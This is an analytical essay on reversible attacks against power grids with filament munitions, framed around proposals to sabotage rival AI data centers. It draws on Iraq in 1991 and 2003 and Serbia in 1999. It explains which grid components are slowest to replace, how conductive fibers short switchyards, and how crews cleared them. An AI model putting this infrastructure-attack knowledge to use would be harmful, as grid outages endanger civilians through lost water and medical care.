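# Switching Off Power Without Destroying It: Reversible Grid Attacks and AI Data Centers

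## How power can be cut without destroying the grid

A reversible attack on a power grid cuts off electricity but leaves the equipment in a condition that repair crews can fix within hours or days. Air forces have bombed power systems in most large wars since 1939, usually to destroy them. The United States tried a milder method in Iraq in 1991, using missiles that scattered conductive fibers over outdoor electrical equipment to short-circuit it. It used later versions of these filament munitions (also called graphite, soft or blackout bombs) in Serbia in 1999 and again in Iraq in 2003.

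Artificial intelligence has given the idea a new use. The data centers that train AI models need enormous amounts of power, and some strategists want states to be able to stop a rival's AI project by sabotage. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal from 2025, would use such threats for deterrence, so that no state tries to dominate AI because the others would sabotage the attempt. Cutting the power seems one of the milder ways to do it, and part of its appeal is as a signal. A government that blacks out a rival's data centers but leaves them able to run again might hope the rival infers that its aims fall well short of conquest, or of ruining the country's economy or government. Whether a power cut can signal this depends largely on the hardware affected, because some parts of a grid can be restored far faster than others.

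### From generator to user

*Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (Griffith, 1994) divides a power system into generation, transmission, distribution and control. Steam or falling water turns a turbine, which spins a generator in the same hall. In the yard outside, a transformer raises the voltage, because less power is lost over long distances at high voltage. Lines on pylons carry the power to a substation near a city or a large factory, where another transformer lowers the voltage, and smaller lines deliver the power to users. Substations also hold the switches and circuit breakers that route the current, many of them outdoors in the switchyard. Operators in a control center shift power from one region to another when something fails.

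Most outages start in the distribution network, at the users' end, where lightning, falling trees and squirrels cause short circuits. Line crews usually fix these within hours, according to the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012), a study of how the US grid would fare under deliberate attack. Crews can also replace transmission towers quickly, unless one falling tower pulls down a long row of others. However, the National Research Council expected repairs to a heavily damaged substation to take weeks, months or longer, depending on whether spare transformers were available.

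Large power transformers are so expensive and reliable that utilities keep few spares. Each is also designed for its particular site and hard to move. A US utility that ordered one in 2020 waited months. By June 2024 the wait was two to four years, according to NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report from a council that advises the US government on infrastructure. A survey from the second quarter of 2025, reported by Power Magazine, found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that raise the voltage at a power plant. In ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026), PwC analysts put the longest waits at four years.

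The wait for replacement transformers is likely to get longer. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect supplies of transformers and other grid equipment to fall well behind US demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages possible by 2030 (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). Data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the gap (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*), so building them for AI is making damage to the grid harder to reverse. These figures are for the US, and a country with a larger transformer industry might have a shorter wait.

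The generator hall takes the longest to restore. Its walls are sturdy, but the turbines and generators inside spin fast and are delicately balanced, and manufacturers do not keep spares in stock. Griffith ranks them behind transformers because a utility can repair or replace a transformer sooner, and can sometimes bypass a failed one. He takes the point about bypassing from a survey by US analysts of North Vietnam's grid after the bombing of December 1972.

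The political scientist Robert Pape, who once taught targeting strategy for the US Air Force, gives the same ranking with shorter times in *Why Trump's Power-Grid Bombing Plan Risks Catastrophe* (2026). He estimates that a country can often restore electricity within weeks of losing transformers, but needs months after losing the core of its power plants. Power may return within weeks despite a four-year wait for new transformers because operators can feed a city from another direction, install a spare, or ration what is left. During a month-long outage in the business district of Auckland, New Zealand, in 1998, the utility got customers to remove lamps from their fixtures and run their air conditioning on fresh air, and the load fell by half. Until the lost transformers are replaced, the grid has less spare capacity, so a second attack would do more harm. Recovery within weeks also depends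 on having enough spares, and the National Research Council thought that a large attack on American substations would destroy more transformers than the spares could replace.

Even an undamaged grid takes time to restart after a general blackout. Engineers call this restart a black start. A power plant needs some electricity from elsewhere to start. Operators bring up separate islands of generators and users, hold each one at a steady voltage and frequency, and then join them. An attacker can therefore cause an outage lasting hours without damaging anything.

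### What the fibers do

Many of the high-voltage conductors in a switchyard are bare metal, spaced far enough apart that the air between them acts as insulation. A filament munition releases a cloud of fine graphite fibers over the yard. Some of the fibers land across two conductors, or between a conductor and something grounded, and carry current across the gap.

The fiber then causes a short circuit. The current vaporizes it but may leave a channel of ionized gas, through which electricity keeps flowing as an arc. GlobalSecurity.org's *CBU-94 "Blackout Bomb"* describes this sequence, including how the arc instantly melts a little metal where it touches each conductor. Protective devices detect the surge and open the circuit breakers, which disconnects that part of the yard. Power then flows through other lines. If those lines overload, their breakers open too, and the blackout spreads beyond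 the place where the fibers fell. Crews have to clear the fibers before closing the breakers, since any left behind can cause another short circuit.

If the attack goes as intended, it leaves a dirty switchyard with some scorched metal, which line crews repair much as they would after a storm, but on a larger scale. The Washington Institute, a think tank, credited the munitions used on Serbia with greatly reducing permanent damage.

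But an arc can do serious damage if it keeps burning, and how long it burns depends on the victim's circuit breakers, not the weapon. If the breakers open in a fraction of a second, little melts. If they are old or badly maintained, or if someone has disabled them to keep a struggling grid running, the current keeps heating whatever it passes through. GlobalSecurity.org lists injuries, fires and explosions that throw metal fragments among the possible results. Large transformers contain flammable oil for cooling and insulation. If a fire reaches one, repairs that would have taken hours can take years.

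During the Second World War, Griffith recounts, the Luftwaffe developed a bomb that used the same electrical principle as the soft bomb but was meant to cause destruction. It would drop a cable across power lines, and its planners expected the short circuit to start a fire that would bring down the poles. The Luftwaffe never used it in combat because the aircraft would have had to fly dangerously low.

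Published accounts of the modern weapon are incomplete, because the Pentagon has declined to describe it and GlobalSecurity.org marks several of its own statements as probable rather than known. But engineers understand the physics of electrical arcs well, and it gives no reason to treat a filament attack as harmless to equipment; at best, the attack makes serious damage less likely.

### Three meanings of "reversible"

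People who call an attack reversible may mean that the attacker can undo it, as an intruder who has locked a computer system can hand back the key. They may also mean that the victim can repair the damage quickly, or that the population suffers no further harm once the power is back. An attack can be reversible in one of these senses and not the others. Filament munitions are never reversible in the first sense, because the attacker can stop dropping fibers but can't retrieve those already dropped.

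Filaments dropped to cut power can also destroy equipment, as they did in the Iraqi city of al-Nasiriyya. On March 22, 2003, three US cruise missiles dropped filaments on the station that linked the city to its power plant. Human Rights Watch, whose researchers visited afterwards, found that a short circuit from the fibers had started a fire that destroyed three transformers. The next day a US aircraft strafed a second station and destroyed three more transformers, so the filaments were not the only cause of the thirty-day power outage that followed.

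Power returned after a month, which Human Rights Watch thought was much faster than rebuilding a power plant and attributed partly to the choice of weapon. Service was restored, but the burned transformers were scrap. Water purification had stopped with the power, and people dug up pipes outside their homes to find something to drink. The director of the general hospital reported diarrheal infections from contaminated water, but said that nobody had died as a direct result of the power loss. Humanitarian lawyers call indirect harm like these infections reverberating effects, and it can outlast the blackout. Even if a crew restores power by morning, a patient whose ventilator has no backup can die overnight.

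The law of war limits both what may be attacked and how much civilian harm an attack may cause. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a military objective is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage. Neutralization means denying the enemy the use of an object without destroying it, so a temporary power cut must meet the same test as a bombing. The rule of proportionality forbids attacking even a military objective if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Power stations are hard cases because most are dual-use, serving both civilians and armed forces. Lawyers argued over them again in 2026, when the United States threatened Iran's power stations. Human Rights Watch could not identify any contribution to Iraqi military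 action by the two stations in al-Nasiriyya.

### Pain that stops on compliance

A limited power cut would have to follow a logic that the economist Thomas Schelling worked out in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling distinguishes brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or blocks something directly and needs no decision from the enemy, as when an attacker cuts the power to a shell factory to stop the production of shells. Coercion hurts, or threatens to hurt, so that the enemy will decide to do something. Cutting the power to a capital so that the government will withdraw its army is coercion. Schelling remarks that the difference lies as often in the intent as in the instrument, and one blackout can do both.

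Coercion, unlike brute force, requires the victim to know what the attacker wants and to believe that the pain depends on its answer. That belief takes both a threat that more harm will follow if the victim refuses and an assurance that the harm will end if it agrees. People tend to forget the assurance, but a victim that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason to give way. Recoverable pressure is harm that the victim believes will stop and can be repaired if it complies. An attacker with limited aims would most want to keep the victim from seeing the attack as economic war, in which the target is the victim's wealth and productive capacity as a whole.

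The best argument for leaving the equipment intact is that the attacker can then offer to restore power if the victim gives in. An attacker who has wrecked a turbine can't make that offer. An intact power plant standing idle is more like a hostage. Schelling uses the same comparison, but points out that returning a kidnap victim unharmed for a ransom does not make kidnapping nonviolent. A government may likewise resent what it was forced to concede, even if its grid comes back undamaged.

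Schelling explains what coercion requires but not how often bombing achieves it. Pape (1996) studied more than thirty air campaigns in *Bombing to Win*. He distinguishes punishment, which hurts civilians so that their government will stop fighting, from denial, which persuades a government that its military strategy cannot succeed. Pape concludes that the successful campaigns worked by denial, while attacks on the economy, the population or the leaders failed.

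Attacking electric power works poorly as both punishment and denial. *Counter Electrical Generation and Distribution* (Hills 2012), a study by a US Navy captain, quotes Pape as saying that punishment makes people angrier at the attacker than at their own government. He also says that denial fails because nearly all military and government facilities have backup generators, so the loss falls on water pumps, refrigerators and ordinary factories. Griffith's figures support the point about denial. In the early 1990s the US Department of Defense used about 1 percent of the country's electricity, field units brought their own generators, and the armed forces would have had priority for whatever power the grid still supplied.

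The earlier wars that Hills reviews mostly support this. North Koreans worked around the bombing of their power plants by staggering factory shifts and buying small generators, and their weapons came from abroad anyway. North Vietnam's government sent its remaining power to essential users. Germany fits less well. Allied planners largely passed over its power stations, but the American survey after the war concluded that destroying them would have seriously hurt arms production. Griffith accordingly considers attacks on electricity sound only for slowing war production in a long war against a country that makes its own weapons. A data center in the middle of training a model resembles an arms factory more than an army in the field, so the poor record of power cuts as coercion does not settle whether a power cut could directly delay an AI project.

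According to War on the Rocks, scholars soon complained that Pape's categories were too mechanistic, and *Bombing to Win Pape's Denial in the Nuclear Age* argues that air power on its own seldom achieves denial either. A more important limitation here is that the attackers in Germany, Korea and Vietnam used explosives and wanted to destroy the equipment, usually alongside much other bombing. Those campaigns therefore provide little evidence about a power cut that the attacker meant the victim to repair.

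In theory, a government has little reason to concede if crews can restore the power within days. Schelling would reply that "it is the expectation of more violence that gets the wanted behavior," not the damage already done. The attacker must therefore be able to cut the power again, and the victim must believe that this will happen if it refuses and will not happen if it agrees. But repeated attacks lead the victim to buy generators and stock spare parts, as the North Koreans did, and each new round of arcs could burn a transformer. By the fourth or fifth blackout, a government might reasonably stop regarding any of them as temporary.

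An attacker could instead try to increase the pressure from a single attack by making the outage last, but the attack would then no longer look limited. In the 2026 essay, Pape calls the loss of transformers "disruption" and the loss of generating plant "collapse", and expects a country without power for six months to lose hospital equipment, running water and much of its food supply. Even if the government complied on the first day, restoring power could still take months.

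## Iraq, 1991 and 2003: attacks planned to be repairable that were not

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and from January 17, 1991 a coalition led by the United States bombed Iraq with aircraft and missiles for 43 days to drive it out. President George H. W. Bush wanted the bombing to do as little lasting damage to Iraq's economy as possible. The air planners took this to mean that they should turn the power off but leave the power plants able to run again. By the end of the war, the coalition had put almost 88 percent of Iraq's generating capacity out of use and had hit boilers and generator halls about as often as transformers and switchyards.

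These findings come from the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), written by a team of civilians and officers under Eliot Cohen, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University. The team had the planners' files and notes but no Iraqi records, so its findings on damage are much firmer than those on how the blackout affected the Iraqi government.

### Why the planners wanted the power off

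Colonel John Warden, an air strategist at the Pentagon, drafted the first plan for the air campaign with his staff in August 1990. He knew the American survey of the bombing of Germany, which concluded that the Allies had been wrong to leave the power stations mostly alone. But that conclusion was about arms production in a war lasting years. In 1991 the US command planned for about thirty days of bombing, and by January the planners had other reasons for attacking Iraq's power stations.

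The planners expected a sudden power cut to force the government and armed forces onto backup generators. They thought ministries would work less well, surges might damage the computerized telephone exchanges, and radar and command posts might falter. They also believed that making and storing chemical and biological weapons took a lot of electricity, though nobody had worked out how much. They knew that Iraq's important facilities had generators, so they paired the attack on electricity with one on the refined fuel those generators burned.

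Brigadier General Buster Glosson, a senior planner in Riyadh, also hoped that a blackout in Baghdad would weaken Saddam Hussein's hold on the country by showing that he could not keep the lights on. Some of Warden's staff who had traveled in the region said a blackout would have little effect on popular morale, pointing out that Iraqi farmers still plowed by hand. Others on the staff replied that oil money had made people in the cities dependent on electricity.

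All these aims required a sudden power cut lasting some weeks, but not the destruction of turbines. The planners therefore agreed to target transformers, switchyards and control buildings, and to avoid generator halls, boilers and turbines. US analysts thought a bombed switchyard would take about a year to repair with Western help and a generator hall about five, Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post (*Allied Air War Struck Broadly in Iraq*, 1991). So even this restrained plan, if carried out with explosives, would cause damage lasting far longer than the war. Only the filament warheads could cut power in a way that Iraqi crews could reverse in days.

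### Fibers first, then explosives

Navy ships fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at electrical sites on the first night and again during the next two days. The U.S. Air Force lists these attacks in the weapons volume of its survey, but the public edition omits the number of missiles. Some Tomahawks carried carbon fibers instead of explosives, according to a 1992 Aviation Week article that Griffith cites.

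On February 23, 1991, Iraqi officials took reporters around Baghdad's damaged power stations for the first time since the bombing began. The manager of the Doura plant in the south of the city, Zouheir Abdul-Hadi, showed them handfuls of shiny, gossamer-like fibers, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. The fibers had landed on power lines and substations on January 17 and short-circuited nearly the whole system. Two days later, Abdul-Hadi said, the coalition bombed the power station itself.

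Popular accounts credit the filament warheads with disabling about 85 percent of Iraq's electricity supply. The U.S. Air Force survey gives a similar figure, 88 percent, but for all weapons over the whole war, so the popular accounts probably attribute the effect of the entire campaign to one weapon.

Cohen's team did not estimate how much of the loss each weapon caused, but it did list the damaged power plants, with each plant's capacity and the aircraft or missiles that attacked it. The four plants attacked only by Tomahawks (Bayji in the north, and Doura, Baghdad South and Taji in and around the capital) had about 27 percent of Iraq's capacity. Aircraft attacked the other plants on the list, which had about twice as much capacity in total. The list does not separate filament warheads from explosive ones, and if Abdul-Hadi was right, both kinds hit Doura. Filaments must therefore have caused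 well below 27 percent of the lasting damage. Their effect on the first night may have been wider, since such blackouts can spread, but it need not have lasted.

Some evidence suggests that the gentler attack worked. At the same four plants, most of the generators and turbines survived the first strikes, and the plants stopped supplying power because they had lost their connection to the grid. A filament attack should have this effect, although explosives in a switchyard could also cause it. By the time the plants could have been reconnected, further strikes had damaged generators, turbines and transformers badly enough to keep them out of use for the rest of the war.

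### How the restraint was lost

The guidance on aimpoints in Glosson's memo did not reach all the units attacking electrical targets until early February, after the heaviest attacks were over. The coalition struck eighteen power plants and nine transformer stations during the war, including eleven of the plants and seven of the stations in the first two days.

The master plan often named a power plant without specifying which part to hit, so the officers who turned the plan into daily orders, or weapons officers in the flying units, made that choice. American targeting officers had learned in training to prefer large aimpoints, such as generator halls, to small ones, such as transformers, mainly because of past experience with unguided bombs, which many aircraft still carried in 1991. In northern Iraq, F-111E bombers flew about forty sorties against power plants with ordinary bombs and cluster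 bombs, which were poorly suited to hitting a transformer without also hitting the building beside it.

The planners also may have attacked more plants than they needed to. They went after most of Iraq's twenty-five, but intelligence analysts concluded after the war that hitting as few as three major plants at once would probably have shut down the national grid. Keeping it down would have been harder, though, because Iraq could generate 9,500 megawatts and had never needed more than about 5,160. Its engineers could have lost several plants and still restarted much of the system.

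A larger problem was that the planners could not tell whether the power was off. It seems nobody photographed a power plant in central or northern Iraq from the air or from space until January 21. Aircrew reports and weather satellites showed most cities in central and southern Iraq dark by the second night, yet on January 18 Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula, one of the main planners in Riyadh, noted that intelligence analysts feared the grid was coming back. Deptula did not seem convinced until January 23 that at least half of the system in those regions was down. Meanwhile, Iraqi engineers were switching off plants themselves. The manager of the Nasiriyah plant, one of the country's largest, disconnected it on January 19 and stopped generating, although the bombing had not damaged it enough to force a shutdown.

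Photographs showed such effects poorly, and most plants were attacked between two and five times. Any attacker who wants reversible damage will face this difficulty, because an intact plant that has stopped running looks much like one that is about to start, whereas a collapsed roof is easy to confirm. Commanders who must be certain that the power will stay off have a reason to cause visible damage. Nothing on record ties Deptula's note to the strike on Doura the following day, but the worry it describes would have been a sufficient reason for that strike.

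Coalition forces bombed some plants for reasons that had little to do with the blackout. They hit the Hartha plant in Basra thirteen times. Planners feared that it might power the pumps supplying oil to trenches in southern Kuwait, where Iraq meant to set the oil on fire in the path of a ground attack. To make sure Hartha was hit repeatedly, they named it a "dump target" for Navy and Marine aircraft.

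General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander, said two weeks into the bombing that he had never intended to destroy all of Iraq's power, because civilians would suffer unduly. By then, according to Gellman, the national grid had been dead for about a week. Cohen's team accepted that the coalition had probably done more damage than was necessary from an engineering standpoint.

### Warden's leverage

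Nearly four months after the war, Iraq could generate only 20 to 25 percent as much electricity as before. Pentagon analysts compared this to the country's capacity in 1920. A Harvard public health team visited most of the generating plants and found that seventeen out of twenty were damaged or destroyed, including eleven that were total losses.

Warden told Gellman that the damage gave the coalition a long-term advantage. "Saddam Hussein cannot restore his own electricity," Warden said, and the coalition could offer to let people in to fix it once he agreed to its terms. Another Air Force planner said the message to the Iraqi public was that the coalition would repair their electricity if they got rid of Saddam. An officer who helped plan the campaign said that the attacks on infrastructure were meant to speed up the effect of economic sanctions.

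Warden's leverage was a form of recoverable pressure, but it depended on damage that Iraq could not repair alone, so it grew as the attack became more destructive. A filament attack works differently because the victim can clear its switchyards without help.

That is hard to reconcile with Bush's instruction, and leverage may have been largely an afterthought. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, the planners had instead assumed that Saddam would soon fall after a decisive defeat and that the coalition would then help a new government restore power quickly. William Arkin of Greenpeace, a prominent critic of the bombing who inspected many of the sites, said he had found no evidence of intentional damage for postwar leverage. Gellman's sources also said that leverage mattered most for targets bombed late in the war, while most attacks on electricity came early. But Gellman was quoting officers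 who had planned the campaign, and they had no obvious reason to invent a motive that made it look harsher.

Iraq did not need the help to restore Baghdad's electricity. Analysts had expected repairs to the city's main power plant to take two years, but by mid-1992 it was reportedly working at 90 percent of its prewar capacity. The capital had no blackouts during a very hot summer, even though almost everyone with an air conditioner ran it at full power. UN sanctions were still in force, and Saddam continued to defy the UN's terms. This account comes from a newspaper report from Baghdad. The government favored the capital over the rest of the country, so other regions may have waited longer.

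The promise to repair the grid once Saddam had gone also gave Saddam himself no reason to give in. It was aimed at the Iraqi population. Kurds in the north and Shiites in the south did rebel after the war, but the government crushed them.

### Water, sewage and the death toll

Abdul-Hadi told the reporters at Doura, "When you cut electricity, you cut water." Iraq's cities relied on electricity to pump and purify their water and to treat their sewage. When the power failed, untreated sewage contaminated the water supply, and hospitals lost power just as the infections arrived. An early assessment reproduced by Human Rights Watch called the effect on Iraq's infrastructure "near-apocalyptic" and described a society that had been thrown back to a pre-industrial age but still depended on modern energy and technology.

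The bombing directly killed relatively few civilians for a campaign of this size. Greenpeace estimated 2,278 deaths. Estimates of later deaths are many times higher and still disputed.

In May 1991 the Harvard team projected that at least 170,000 children under five would die in the coming year from the delayed effects of the bombing. It reported epidemic levels of cholera and typhoid and acute malnutrition, and blamed the loss of fuel and transport links as well as electricity. The Pentagon did not seriously dispute the projection at the time, but the team made it before anyone knew how fast Iraq would restore its power.

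Arkin estimated that there were 70,000 to 90,000 more civilian deaths than normal between April and December 1991, based on a survey that asked households about deaths since the war. Beth Osborne Daponte, a demographer at the US Census Bureau, estimated that the war's indirect effects on health caused more than 100,000 deaths.

Griffith thought all these figures were well above the number of deaths caused by the loss of electricity. He objected that the household survey covered only 9,034 households and did not use hospital records. He also compared Iraq with Japan in 1944, where about 4,600 people in a population of 13 million died of dysentery and typhoid. He calculated that if 70,000 of 18 million Iraqis had died, the death rate would have been almost twenty times Japan's.

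The comparison between Iraq and Japan is weaker than it looks. Griffith's figures for the two diseases in Japan add up to about 35 deaths per 100,000 people. The Iraqi rate is 388, about eleven times as high. The Iraqi figure also counts extra deaths from every cause, not just two diseases, and no bombing campaign had targeted Japan's power plants. A household survey is not necessarily worse than hospital records, because many people in a country without power or fuel die at home, where hospitals don't record their deaths.

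Griffith also objected that the estimates ignored the return of electricity, which he dated to the summer of 1991. But Gellman reported in late June 1991 that generation was at a quarter of the prewar level or less, and the recovery that Cohen's team described came in 1992. Most of the deaths in Arkin's estimate would have happened before that recovery. Cohen's team also argued that Iraq's quick repairs help to show that the damage was not excessive, but repairs in 1992 came too late to help children who had caught cholera in 1991.

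A better objection is that the rise in the death rate after the war reflects the effects of sanctions, wrecked transport and a crushed rebellion as well as those of failed water pumps. Cohen's team stressed that Saddam had seized Kuwait, refused the UN's conditions for selling oil to buy food and medicine, and given officials priority in the distribution of goods. It concluded that it was wrong to blame the deaths solely or even primarily on damage to the grid. Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths due to the loss of electricity alone. It is much harder to doubt that the blackout contributed to the deaths by disrupting water and sewage systems, though the planners had not set out to cause this harm.

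### A prisoner's study of the blackout

Griffith had seen some of the blackout himself. He was a weapons officer on an F-15E, and the Iraqis captured him after his aircraft went down on January 19, 1991. Most of the places his guards took him during his six weeks in captivity had no electricity. The two exceptions were the underground headquarters of military intelligence, which had lights, heating, ventilation and a working kitchen, and a regional headquarters of the intelligence service, where he rode an elevator down to his cell.

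Two buildings are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the rest of the evidence. The Air Force historian Richard Davis, in a passage reposted by the Danish Peace Academy, writes that the loss of power forced Iraq's air defense network onto backup generators, and that planners expected the generators' uneven output to disrupt sensitive electronics. Cohen's team looked for but did not find hard evidence that the blackout had hampered Iraq's leaders or changed public attitudes toward them.

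After the war, Griffith compared Iraq with earlier campaigns against electrical systems and with plans against Germany and Japan that the Allies never carried out. In each campaign, the attackers achieved the physical result they wanted.

| Campaign | Generating capacity lost | Main purpose | Outcome, according to Griffith |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea, 1952 | 90% | Make the war costlier for the leaders | A two-week national blackout, then more than a year of further war |
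| North Vietnam, 1967 | 85% | Make the war costlier for the leaders | About 2,000 portable generators supplied priority users, and the war went on |
| North Vietnam, 1972 | Almost 90% | Interrupt supplies, then force a peace agreement | An agreement followed, but the part played by electricity is unclear |
| Iraq, 1991 | Over 90% | Paralyze the leadership and armed forces | Perhaps some temporary confusion, but no paralysis |

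Griffith concluded from these cases that bombing lowers civilian morale but tends to make people apathetic rather than rebellious. He found that leaders who have gone to war usually care more about what they are fighting over than about the power plants, may lose their positions if they back down, and keep their own electricity. The armed forces may be confused for a short while as they switch to generators. The only purpose he thought such attacks might serve was reducing war production in a long war.

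He also found that planners kept making two mistakes. They collected facts about how much power a country produced but learned little about who used it or what would happen without it. They also assumed that the enemy would do nothing, when every country in the table coped with the loss through rationing, repairs or imports.

When American aircraft destroyed North Korea's power plants in June 1952, the British Labour Party protested that the attack might wreck the peace talks, while members of the US Congress complained that it should have come sooner. Griffith suspected that the Communist governments received mixed signals about what the allies intended. An attacker may intend a strike as limited pressure, but the other side also hears what others say about it.

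He recommended that the United States stop attacking national power systems in the limited wars it was likely to fight, because the military gain was small and the harm to civilians would turn opinion against it. If the real aim was to disable communications or computers, he said, the Air Force should find ways to attack those directly.

Griffith's evidence is limited because he had only a handful of campaigns to study, each of which included other bombing, and most of the information on Iraq was still classified. He discusses carbon fibers only in a footnote, so his advice mainly concerns destruction. A power cut lasting a few days would weaken his argument about civilian suffering, but not his argument about leaders.

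### Nasiriyah and the lesson of 1991

American planners changed their approach. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq again in December 1998, they did not attack the power or telephone networks. The only economic target was an oil refinery linked to smuggling. According to the Washington Institute, the strike was designed to disable it for six months with little pollution.

In the 2003 invasion, the United States attacked Iraq's electricity distribution equipment but not its power plants. A senior officer at US Central Command told Human Rights Watch, for its report *Off Target*, that most of these attacks used carbon fibers meant to disable equipment temporarily. George H. W. Bush's planners had wanted something close to this in 1991, and the results were far milder than the destruction of the national grid would have been.

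At least one possible exception occurred on April 3, 2003, when about 90 percent of Baghdad lost power. The Center for Economic and Social Rights (CESR), an advocacy group, attributed the outage to damage at Doura, the plant where Abdul-Hadi had collected his fibers twelve years earlier. If the officer at Central Command was right that generation was off limits, a planned strike on the plant did not cause the damage.

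The clearest failure was the month-long outage at Nasiriyah. After the filament fire, the city depended entirely on its northern station, which aircraft strafed a day later. An engineer there told Human Rights Watch that the strafing had also destroyed the air conditioning, and that equipment the gunfire had missed then overheated.

With the northern station intact, the city might have kept some power while crews rewired the burned one. This account comes from a single organization's visit in May 2003, but its researchers saw the melted wires, the fibers and the holes from aircraft cannon, and interviewed staff from the power plant and the northern station. Further north, in the town of Rafi, they found another transformer station that air strikes had badly damaged.

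The hospital in Nasiriyah ran its generators to their limit and gave up some services to keep treating the wounded. Human Rights Watch concluded that armed forces should never attack power generation, and should attack distribution only in ways that disable it temporarily. Griffith went further and opposed attacking the grid at all.

By 2003 the United States had learned to spare the generator hall, although it had a selfish reason, since it was about to occupy Iraq and would have to supply its electricity. But it still kept attacking after the fibers had worked. It hit Doura with explosives two days after the fibers in 1991, and strafed Nasiriyah one day after them in 2003. Two senior officers at Central Command declined to explain why the United States had attacked either of the Nasiriyah stations.

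## Serbia, 1999: from filaments to explosives in three weeks

The United States used filaments against Serbia between its two wars with Iraq, this time because an ally would not agree to the use of explosives. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, by then a federation of Serbia and Montenegro, on March 24, 1999. It wanted President Slobodan Milošević to withdraw his forces from Kosovo, a Serbian province whose people were mostly ethnic Albanians. Soon after the bombing started, his forces drove some 700,000 Albanians into neighboring countries.

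Many allied leaders had expected Milošević to give in within days. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air campaign, had about 90 targets for the first three nights, and his superiors kept telling him he would not need more. Stephen Hosmer's Air Force-funded RAND study, *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (2001), reports that Short would have cut Belgrade's power on the first night if the allies had let him.

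NATO left the grid alone for almost six weeks. At a summit in late April its leaders agreed to hit more of Serbia's infrastructure, but French President Jacques Chirac still opposed attacking Belgrade's power supply with explosives, which would disable it for a long time. American planners quietly asked French officers what he might accept instead. They came up with filaments, which could cut the power for at least a few hours, and Chirac agreed.

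### From the first blackout to the last

Early on May 3, F-117 stealth aircraft dropped filament bombs on five transformer yards, and about 70 percent of the country lost power. Three of the yards, at Obrenovac, Bajina Bašta and Drmno, served large power plants. NATO repeated the attack on the night of May 7–8. Two weeks later it began bombing the grid with explosives.

| Date | Weapon | Targets | Supply lost | Time to restore |
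| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2–3 | Filaments | Transformer yards at Obrenovac, Bajina Bašta, Drmno, Niš and Novi Sad | About 70% of the country | About 15 hours |
| May 7–8 | Filaments | Transformer yards | Unclear | About 4 hours |
| May 22 | Laser-guided bombs | Transformer yards and other power facilities | About 70% | Weeks or months for what the bombs destroyed |
| From May 24, three nights | Explosives | Power facilities in Belgrade, Novi Sad and Niš | About 80% of Serbia | Weeks or months for what the bombs destroyed |
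| May 28 | Explosives | Transmission pylons along the Sava River | Unclear | Unclear |

Some accounts of the war date the first explosive attacks to May 24, the start of three nights of raids that left millions of people without electricity or water. Hosmer dates them to May 22, and he is probably right, because he cites a Yugoslav army bulletin on the raids of that day and the following night. The same bulletin seems to be the main source for the 70 percent figure. The army had a motive to stress the harm to civilians, but the figure is close to others from that week. Democracy Now! reported the attack on the pylons at the time, citing Serbia's national grid.

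NATO struck at least fifteen transformer yards between May 22 and June 2. Hosmer also counts nine major generating facilities among the targets destroyed or damaged by then. The two counts probably overlap, since a power plant has its own transformer yard, and we can't tell from either how often bombs hit generator halls. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force* puts the electric power capacity destroyed at 35 percent, yet 80 percent of Serbia was without power at the worst moment. As in Iraq, much of the system stopped because it had lost its connections.

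Even so, the outages were long. At the beginning of June, Belgrade was receiving about 6 percent of its normal supply, and most of the city had no running water. Cole (2000) writes in *Warplanes* that the bombs knocked out 70 percent of civilian electricity "for weeks or months." Rerouting probably shortened many outages, but nobody seems to have published a daily record of the recovery.

### Vacuum cleaners, lye and starch

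About 500 people needed 15 hours to clear the yards after the first filament attack, according to StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2000). Five days later, with practice, the same workers needed only four hours.

These figures are often repeated, but they may all come from one estimate. Cole, writing for the same website, also gives them, and neither article gives a source. William Arkin, who had inspected the bombed sites in Iraq, published the same two numbers in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* a few months later. The order of magnitude is probably right, because a wartime Irish Times article, *Filament bombs are `psychological' weapons*, independently reports that the outages lasted several hours and that the Serbs cleaned up quickly.

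*NATO attack on FR Yugoslavia in 1999*, a Serbian account by Anđelković-Lukić and Radović (2024), reports a much longer outage, in which the whole power system stood still for 70 hours. It attributes the outage to filaments but gives no dates, and the figure may include damage from explosives. "Restored" can also mean different things. It took 15 hours to remove enough fiber to restart the equipment, and finding every strand would have taken longer.

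Each bomb held 202 canisters, each with 147 spools of about 450 feet of thread, so one bomb could scatter some 2,500 miles of thread for crews to find. Much of it missed the equipment and caught on trees, roofs and fences. When the wind rose, it blew this thread into yards that crews had already cleaned, which Cole compares to a fresh attack.

The threads used on Serbia in 1999 were made of glass and aluminum, although journalists and officers usually call the weapon a carbon-fiber or graphite bomb. That name fits the warheads used on Iraq in 1991. The Serbs passed samples to Russia, where analysts identified the materials. Anđelković-Lukić and Radović, who work at Serbia's Military Technical Institute, later got the same result with an electron microscope. Each fiber has a layer of glass bonded to a layer of metal, and the metal is about 94 percent aluminum.

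Crews removed what they could with hand tools and vacuum cleaners. They treated what was left on the ground with a 5 percent solution of sodium hydroxide (lye), which eats away aluminum and leaves glass that doesn't conduct. Lye would have done nothing to the graphite that fell on Baghdad. To stop the wind from lifting loose fibers, the crews sprinkled the soil with diluted starch or with water glass, a liquid silicate that dries hard. According to StrategyPage, the Serbs also shared their cleaning methods with Russia, so within months of the weapon's use at least one other country knew how to recover from it.

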